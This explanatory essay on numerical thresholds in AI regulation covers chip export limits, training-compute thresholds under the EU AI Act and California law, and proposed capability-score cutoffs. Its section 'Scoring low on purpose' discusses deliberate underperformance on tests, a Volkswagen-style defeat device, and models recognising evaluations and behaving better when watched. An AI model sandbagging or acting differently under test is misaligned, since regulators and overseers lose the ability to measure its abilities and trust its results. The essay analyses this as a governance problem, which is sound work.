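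Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies processing power with a combined score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That limit equals about 760 H200s or 5,070 H20s. Redesigning chips to be weaker no longer does much to avoid the licence requirement, because each chip adds less to the score but the customer needs more of them.

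The rule counts "linked" data centres together to prevent a company from splitting its Chinese business between sites and keeping each one under 12 million. Data centres are linked if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole, but people could disagree about which sites meet this definition. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises companies to check whether the government might add their sites together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

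The new limit is also harder to check. A laboratory can measure a chip before it leaves the United States, but a data centre can change its customers at any time. Whoever applies the limit has to know who rents the chips and where each customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. The nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice between seismic magnitude and yield.

The limit appears to be binding. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News.

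The same rule rescinded most of an earlier attempt to limit totals, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. It would have let most countries import chips with a combined score of 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Another rule from that month deals with chip factories, which may not know how a customer's finished chip will perform. It presumes that an advanced chip needs a licence, but lets factories rebut this in some cases by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-speed memory, this limit is due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Officials had to justify each increase in the MTOPS limit after industry asked for it, but they scheduled these increases in advance, without being sure that chips would improve at that pace.

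### What the limits cost China

The 2022 limits mostly failed because Nvidia built chips right up to them. Nvidia did the same with the 2023 limits, but those mostly worked, at least for training AI models, because a chip just under the line was worse than one above it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published the details in December 2024. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data between chips. If they did so only because of the H800's slower links, the 2022 limits took up about 15 per cent of each chip's processing capacity, plus the engineers' time. The real loss was probably smaller, because H100s would also have had to exchange data between machines, over network equipment that Nvidia had not slowed down. That is a small effect for a rule meant to keep the most powerful chips out of China.

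For training, the H20 was a much worse substitute. Matching the peak processing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. They would use nearly four times as much electricity, based on rated power of 400 watts for each H20 and 700 for each H800. Coordinating that many chips would also waste some of their capacity.

But companies also use chips to run models after training them. A model must repeatedly read its parameters from memory as it writes text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory is 19 per cent faster than the H100's, which can make it the better chip for this work. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training models far more than running them. As companies use more of their computing to run models, a limit on processing power alone covers less of what the government wants to restrict.

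These comparisons cover only chips that China could buy legally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, perhaps at data centres abroad. If so, the best-funded Chinese laboratories avoided some of the H20's disadvantages by not using it for their largest training runs.

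That would not make the limits worthless, since smuggling and foreign rentals add cost and risk. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His company had trained a leading model on chips designed to fit the 2022 limits, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the later limits hurt. But China's refusal of most H200s in 2026 makes the limits' current effect harder to measure, because Chinese companies now lack some computing power that Washington would have let them buy.

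## Training-compute thresholds for AI models

Export limits restrict which chips a company can sell. Other laws regulate the AI models trained on those chips and set thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as high.

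Nobody can test how dangerous a model is before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, so lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for danger, much as they use age as a stand-in for maturity.

### Counting to 10²⁵

One way to count starts from the model. A language model contains a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the error smaller. For each token, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. So the total is roughly:

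training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other way starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published most of the details. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and reported 30.84 million chip-hours, equal to about 78 days on all of them. At a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of about 40 per cent, the second formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵. Both results are about four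 times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one.

The two results differ by 16 per cent, which is less than usual. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared both kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which for Llama is 4.1 × 10²⁵.

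A factor of 1.4 makes no difference to Llama, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold is counted as over it. If one method gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ and the other gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10²⁵, which puts the model over the threshold, though its developer could honestly have reported a figure below it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the estimate is within 30 per cent. The guidelines at least set the acceptable error in advance, which the American and Soviet governments never did for nuclear yields.

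What counts as training is harder to settle. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move in these practice games and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Including the games makes the total more than 500 times as large. The researchers would include them because they were useful mainly for training that program. For the same reason, they would leave out "synthetic data", text that one model writes for another to train on, since any developer could reuse it. But the introductory part of the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward the total. If regulators followed the researchers, a developer could shift computing from training to generating better training data, and so build a more capable model while staying under the threshold.

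### What happens above the threshold

The main American and European thresholds differ in what they require as well as in size:

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, rescinded January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about the training, its security and the results of safety tests |
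| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

The European duties have applied since August 2025, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the Commission could not fine model developers for the first year. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

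All these thresholds trigger extra duties. A developer may train a model of any size if it carries out those duties, whereas the Soviet Union could not have made a 500-kiloton weapon test lawful by doing more paperwork. Compliance is therefore a fairly small burden for the largest companies. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would have to give up 98 per cent of its compute to get below the European threshold, a far greater sacrifice than carrying out the duties. Nvidia, by contrast, could make chips that fell below the 2023 limit and still sell them.

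A smaller company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations might well trim it to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at roughly $7 million, so the legal and testing work could add noticeably to such a company's expenses. But outsiders would struggle to see runs bunching just below the threshold, because their compute estimates can be off by a factor of two, which would scatter those runs across both sides of it.

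### A proposed cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap training compute. Countries that joined would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the 10²⁴ limit.

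The treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could practically break it with a group small enough to escape registration. But the same chips would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days, so some runs that the treaty is meant to monitor could go unseen.

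A cap has to withstand much more pressure than a trigger. The 150-kiloton limit and the 14-day embryo limit required little sacrifice at first, but MIRI's cap would stop companies from doing something they already do and expect to make a lot of money from. Mistakes would also do more harm. If a regulator wrongly places a model above a trigger, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but the same mistake under a cap bans the model.

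The drafters also expected the number to go out of date, because a run of 10²⁴ operations will produce a more capable model as training methods improve. The draft would therefore restrict research into better methods and allow the cap to come down. Inspectors can count chips, but a research ban would require somebody to judge which work is dangerous. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

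### Powers of ten

Every threshold in these laws is a power of ten, like nearly all the sums of money people named in Schelling's matching test. This is weak evidence that lawmakers chose the numbers for their salience, because estimates of training compute are too imprecise to justify choosing between, say, 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵. But proposals to change the thresholds also move them by whole powers of ten, even though 3 × 10²⁵ would be no harder to measure.

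Precedent has mattered more in the United States. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order less than 15 months after it was issued, but states adopted its threshold of 10²⁶. California's legislature used it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, along with a cost threshold of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act.

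A shared threshold is convenient for developers, but they don't need one. A company can meet the European duties above 10²⁵ and the Californian ones above 10²⁶, just as social media platforms can apply different minimum ages in different places. The tenfold gap between Europe and America has therefore lasted without causing much trouble, and coordination probably does little to keep either number from changing.

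### Knowing before the run starts

The greatest advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. Erben and colleagues describe how a developer's estimate improves as a large run approaches. Three to twelve months beforehand, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have. One to three months beforehand, it has a design and a rough number of parameters, and smaller trial runs then sharpen the estimate. In the last two weeks or so, it commits the chips and has a good idea of the total compute. Training then usually takes two to six months.

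The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. The researchers think a developer should normally be considered to know this when it commits the chips. By then it can estimate the training compute reliably but hasn't yet spent most of the money.

The advance warning that the threshold gives developers is less useful in two situations. A developer that adds a little compute to the same model each month may never reach a single point at which it commits to crossing the threshold. And a European developer can't be sure that a model below 10²⁵ is free of the extra duties, because the Commission may also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones.

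### Declared and undeclared runs

A regulator has to worry about developers who report too little compute or don't report a run at all. To check a declared run, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate based on parameters with the one based on chips, and asking questions if they differ wildly. The regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity the developer used. These comparisons can catch careless mistakes, but the researchers concede that a developer could cheat by supplying false figures that agree with one another.

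Cloud companies' billing records would be better evidence, since they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help or the companies' goodwill. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same company as the cloud provider.

To find an undeclared training run, governments need to know who has enough chips. They could require cloud companies to identify large customers, as banks must, or map big computing clusters using public announcements, satellite images and power consumption. The rescinded US order required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

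This approach works best when a run above the threshold takes up a large part of the developer's computing capacity, which is becoming less common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could use all of it on one run at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would pass 10²⁵ operations in about four hours. Spread over 78 days, like Llama's training, the same run would take about 0.2 per cent of the company's capacity, which is too little to detect by satellite. A company of this size has little reason to hide such a run, since its main models are probably far above the threshold anyway, but a cap of 10²⁴ would give it a reason.

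Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform surprisingly well for the compute their developers report. But this check would wrongly flag an honest developer with a better training method. American officials made the same kind of mistake when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests as if the rock there were the same as in Nevada. Whistleblowers may be the most practical safeguard, because a large training run involves many employees who know how much compute it used.

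Even declared models take work to examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers began. Adding up the operations used to train a model is easy, but 36 people can't study a hundred models closely.

### Arguing that a model is harmless

The AI Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having "high-impact capabilities", but its developer can try to prove that this particular model poses no systemic risk. Because this is a presumption of the kind Rizzo and Whitman discussed, the developer of a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ gains nothing by pointing out that the model is only slightly over the threshold. The developer has to produce evidence about the model itself, and the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts that evidence.

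The evidence is hard to produce at the time the law requires it. A developer that notifies the Commission before training starts has no model to test, so it can only compare its plans with existing models. A developer with a finished model can produce the evidence more easily because it can test the model.

The presumption will also weaken as AI improves, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In 2023, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations was close to the most advanced. A new model trained with that much compute may now be far behind, so its developer can reasonably argue that the presumption is wrong. If many developers do so, the Commission will have to examine models one by one, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

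Like the Supreme Court in the death-penalty cases, the Commission both rules on requests for exemption and can change the cutoff. It can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Unlike the Court, it can exempt one model without changing the threshold for everyone, though a run of exemptions for similar models would still be a strong argument for raising it.

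### The number that has not moved

Several governments and experts have asked the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported revising it. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their advice was independent and did not bind the Commission.

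The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

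The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July but changed nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so the threshold in Article 51(2) is still 10²⁵. The Commission had said it preferred to handle the threshold separately from the wider reform, so the lack of change doesn't show that lawmakers decided to keep it.

Unlike the MTOPS limit on computer exports, the European threshold has stayed the same despite pressure from industry and governments. This may be partly because it doesn't ban models that exceed it, so an outdated threshold mostly creates paperwork for developers and a backlog for the regulator. By December 2026, it had also been fully enforceable for only four months, so it had barely been tested.

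### How many models are above it

Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ operations by about the middle of 2025. The total must be considerably higher now, since Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens more were likely to cross that threshold within months. An exact count isn't possible because many developers no longer publish the figures required for either formula. The first model known to exceed 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

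Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. If tens of models did cross the lower threshold in 2026, the total could reach 103 well before 2028. Erben and colleagues were much less certain, projecting from 25 to 2,007 models for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

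Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, always set at one tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. Erben and colleagues think a regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so a moving threshold would suit their purpose well. But developers would lose some of the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a measure, because a rival's enormous run could change their legal duties halfway through training.

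### Compute and danger drift apart

A fixed threshold goes out of date because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), analysed 231 models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months. If that pace continued after their data ended, the compute needed to match a 10²⁵ model from the end of 2023 would have fallen a long way by the end of 2026:

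| Halving time | Compute needed three years later |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10²² |
| 8 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| 14 months | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 came from improvements that help more as models get bigger, above all the change to the "transformer" design that language models now use. Someone training a small model would have gained much less, so the compute a small developer needs may fall more slowly than the table suggests.

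DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, is a clear example of the drift. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. This is only one pair of models, and Llama's design was not especially economical, so the typical gain over five months is surely smaller. Even so, the European presumption covers Llama and misses V3, which a threshold meant to catch the most capable models should not do.

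Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So there are good reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. A regulator who wants to keep covering every model as capable as a 10²⁵ model from 2023 would need to lower it to around 4 × 10²³. One who wants to cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest known run would need to raise it to 5 × 10²⁵, which would exclude Llama. A threshold of 10²⁵ falls between these two figures, which are more than a hundred times apart, and serves neither purpose well.

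Developers have also changed how they use compute. Most of it used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They now use more of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, and this improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. This compute still counts toward the threshold, but if a little of it adds a lot of capability, the total becomes a poorer guide to what the model can do.

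Some improvements add very little to a model's total training compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained a version of Llama 3.1 405B to prefer answers that another model had rated as useful. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but Erben and colleagues warn that methods that use so little compute can strengthen particular abilities that matter for safety.

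The computing a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward the threshold. A model the size of Llama needs about 810 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much computing. Models trained to reason this way solve problems they would otherwise get wrong, and a customer can run this extra computing long after the developer has finished counting. Erben and colleagues reasonably regard this as outside the scope of a rule for developers, but it means the same training total can now correspond to quite different levels of ability.

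Training compute is also a poor way to distinguish among the leading models, where regulators most want to know which is more dangerous. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but that people did not judge it markedly better than smaller ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. Compute still separates weak models from strong ones when it differs by a factor of a thousand to a million.

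### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), defend using training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to decide what safety measures a model needs. Flagging some harmless models is acceptable if the filter excludes most of the others early and with little effort. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before training starts, when there is no model to test.

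Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and capability was too unstable, that nobody had scientifically justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and that a fixed number would soon be obsolete. DeepSeek's V3, which appeared five months later, supported her view of compute and capability. The Commission's failure to update the threshold by the end of 2026 supports her prediction about obsolescence.

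Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, reply to Hooker that aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models provides the missing justification. That aim is a reason to have a number and revise it often, but not a reason to choose 10²⁶ in particular. This is Holmes's answer again, and it is good enough if the number only decides who gets a closer look. Erben and colleagues also say that regulators should review the threshold continuously. That would meet Hooker's objection if it happened, but she was criticising the laws that governments had already written.

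Their best reply is that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can designate one that falls below it. Heim and Koessler's defence also depends on this power, since a first filter that misses models like V3 is tolerable only if something else catches them. But the Commission listed the criteria for such designations as something to postpone, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It can still designate a model without more detailed criteria, but its 36 evaluators would first have to notice the model and then make an individual case for designating it.

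## Capability-score cutoffs for AI models

Testing a model measures what it can do more directly than counting the operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act targets the most capable models, so a regulator could identify them with tests as well as a compute threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes how to do this. The proposal is not law; the European Commission released it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts.

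The method combines a model's results on several tests into one number. The worked example uses four tests and sets the cutoff at 0.99 because that was the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The researchers picked GPT-4o only as an illustration, and remarked that the figure had come out "by accident" and had no special meaning.

### From four tests to one number

All four tests are public. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has 198 science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competitions, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

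Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on these tests and combined the results by principal component analysis. Each model becomes a point on a graph with one axis per test, and the method finds the line along which the points are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its score. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so the line runs roughly from the weakest models overall to the strongest. The line accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between models. Most of the rest comes from uneven abilities, such as when a model programs much better than its science results would suggest.

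Before drawing the line, the researchers divided each result by how much the models varied on that test. The four tests then counted almost equally, at 23 to 26 per cent each. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier in the final formula because the models' results on it were closest together, so one percentage point there means more. The formula adds up the four weighted results and subtracts a constant:

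score = sum of (multiplier × result) − 5.25

Each result goes in as a fraction between 0 and 1, and subtracting 5.25 makes the average score of the 33 models zero. The table gives the four multipliers and applies them to an invented model close to the line:

| Test | Result | Multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 72% | 2.60 | 1.872 |
| GPQA-diamond | 89 of 198 (44.9%) | 3.27 | 1.470 |
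| MATH-level-5 | 50% | 2.30 | 1.150 |
| HumanEval | 88% | 1.98 | 1.742 |
| Subtract | | | 5.250 |
| Score | | | 0.984 |

This model falls just short of the cutoff. With one more correct answer on GPQA-diamond it would have scored 1.001 and passed it.

Even rounding matters this close to the cutoff. The printed formula, which uses rounded multipliers, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.977, so GPT-4o misses the cutoff that its own results define. With unrounded multipliers, the score is 0.993. A regulator could fix the rounding problem by publishing more decimal places.

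The score seems to correct some of the mistakes of a compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but scored only 0.52, while DeepSeek's V3 is below it and scored 1.83. If the scores are right, that is a good argument for testing models.

Some of the results are plainly wrong. DeepSeek's R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 7 per cent on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would score about 25 per cent and DeepSeek had reported 71.5 per cent. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73 per cent on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled a few gaps in the data with statistical estimates, which may explain Llama's score. They call the exercise a proof of concept and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.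 But they used the faulty results, along with the others, to set the multipliers.

### Seven questions either way

Suppose the invented model has a 45 per cent chance of answering each GPQA-diamond question correctly. It would average about 89 correct answers out of 198, with a standard deviation between runs of √(198 × 0.45 × 0.55), or 7 questions. Each question is worth 3.27 ÷ 198, or 0.0165 points, so 7 questions are worth 0.12. In about 19 runs out of 20, the model would get between 75 and 103 questions right and score between 0.75 and 1.22. Four of the 33 real models have scores in that range. The gap between GPT-4o and the next model down, Mistral Large, is only 0.05, or about three questions.

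Real runs vary less than this, because a model tends to get the same questions right each time. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend averaging three runs, which would cut the standard deviation from 7 questions to 4 or less.

The choice of questions also introduces luck, which repeating the test doesn't remove. The 198 questions are a small sample of all possible hard science questions. A model that happens to know more about the chosen topics will score above its real ability however many times it takes the test. Together, the two kinds of luck amount to about 7 questions in a single run, and halving the part that comes from the choice of questions requires four times as many questions.

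The other tests add less random error because they are longer or have smaller multipliers. MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, adds almost none. By the same calculation, the standard deviation of the whole score is about 0.13, and GPQA-diamond accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance although it has only a quarter of the weight.

To check how errors would affect their results, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of typically 5 percentage points to every test result. About 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes, which is fair if the purpose is to rank models. But the pairs that swap are mostly models with similar scores, and those small differences matter to a developer whose model is near the cutoff, though not to one whose model is far from it.

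A regulator could allow for measurement error in advance, as German police do with speed cameras. If the extra duties began only at a measured score of 1.20, about one in 20 models with a true score of 0.99 would still face them because of measurement error. The regulator would also miss some models whose true scores were above the intended cutoff. Either mistake is tolerable because the score would trigger extra duties, not a ban.

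Random variation between runs would matter more if developers could choose which run to report. A model that averages 96 correct answers has a true score of about 1.10. If chance determines each answer independently, the model has an 18 per cent chance of scoring below the cutoff in one run and a 44 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. Averaging a fixed number of runs solves this only if the regulator knows how many runs the developer made.

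### New tests twice a year

A model with full marks on all four tests would score 4.90. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 33 models, scored 3.11 in early 2025. As models approach full marks, a test becomes "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models were within 1 percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected that HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were getting close to that point. Some tests also have wrong answers in their marking keys, so the real maximum is below 100 per cent, and somebody has to decide by how much.

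The researchers therefore recommend reviewing the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Replacing a test also changes the multipliers, so a score of 0.99 under one edition can't be compared with 0.99 under the next. The reference model goes out of date too. By July 2025, three months before the proposal came out, the researchers thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The choice of reference model has a far bigger effect than luck on the test. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reached GPT-4o's score, but only two reached the 2.79 of o1-preview, the early version of o1.

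Under the old US limit on computer exports, someone had to win an argument to get the number reconsidered. A fixed timetable removes that need, but it would also give developers a chance to lobby twice a year.

The cutoff would move mainly because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model as capable as GPT-4o would fall below the cutoff once enough better models existed, although it could do as much harm as before. This makes sense if the regulator wants its staff to focus on the newest models, whose dangers nobody understands yet, but not if GPT-4o's abilities were dangerous in themselves. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that question to the regulator and don't say that their score measures risk.

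Salience can do little to keep such a number fixed. The researchers also describe a simpler version that averages the four results, which would make GPT-4o's score, and so the cutoff, 0.64. The reference model may stand out more, since "at least as good as GPT-4o" is easier to remember than 0.99. But people would have to learn a new name every time the regulator changed the reference model.

Developers would also get much less advance notice than under a compute threshold, because they can't measure a model's score until they have trained it. They can test unfinished versions and extrapolate from smaller models, though the researchers admit that predicting capability this way is still "elusive". A new edition of the test might also take effect during a long training run.

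Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next stage would screen out models below 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. These percentages are only illustrative, but a small developer could be confident that its model would score below cutoffs like these before it spent anything on training.

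### Scoring low on purpose

People who take exams normally want high marks, but a developer whose model scores near a cutoff that brings extra duties would prefer a slightly lower score. The developer could train the model to do worse on the tests, or test a capable model in a way that doesn't show everything it can do.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' main answer is that a low score is bad for business, because companies use the same tests to advertise their models. This should discourage a developer from lowering a score of 3 to 0.9, but not from lowering 1.001 to 0.984, since no customer will notice a difference of one question. Concern for reputation also won't deter a company that keeps a model for its own use.

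The proposal also includes some direct checks. Developers would not be allowed to train a model on the test questions to raise or lower its score. If the regulator got a substantially better result by the same method, its figure would replace the developer's. This works best for question-and-answer tests, where the regulator can specify the procedure in detail. The full proposal also includes tests in which a model works through a long programming task with software tools. Those results depend much more on the tools the developer supplies, so it is harder to tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a poor set-up.

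Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met a numerical limit only when they were being tested. American rules allowed the cars to emit 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators measured this in a laboratory, running the cars on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Software in the cars recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagens on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The researchers published these results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had used the software. It had sold about 11 million cars with it.

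The limit was clear and the laboratory instruments worked, but the test was predictable and looked nothing like normal driving. From 2017 the European Union added tests on real roads, at first allowing cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in them.

A model can recognise a public test with a fixed format at least as easily as a car's software can detect the rollers used in an emissions test. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep some questions hidden. This helps against a model that has memorised the answers, but less against one that can tell a test question from a customer's question. AI also has no good equivalent of the road test, in which an instrument in the exhaust pipe measures emissions wherever the car goes. Nobody can determine a model's GPQA-diamond score from its ordinary conversations.

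An AI model could learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. OpenAI's system card (the safety assessment published with a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its own analysis the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will deliberately fail it, and the main concern in these reports is that models behave better when they detect signs of being watched. But a cutoff on a score assumes that the score reflects the model's full ability, which is getting harder to check.

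### Thresholds in words

AI companies' safety frameworks for their own models mostly describe dangerous abilities in words rather than scores, and staff judge whether a model has them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. These are standards, much like a "reasonable and proper" speed. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was above CB-1 and below CB-2.

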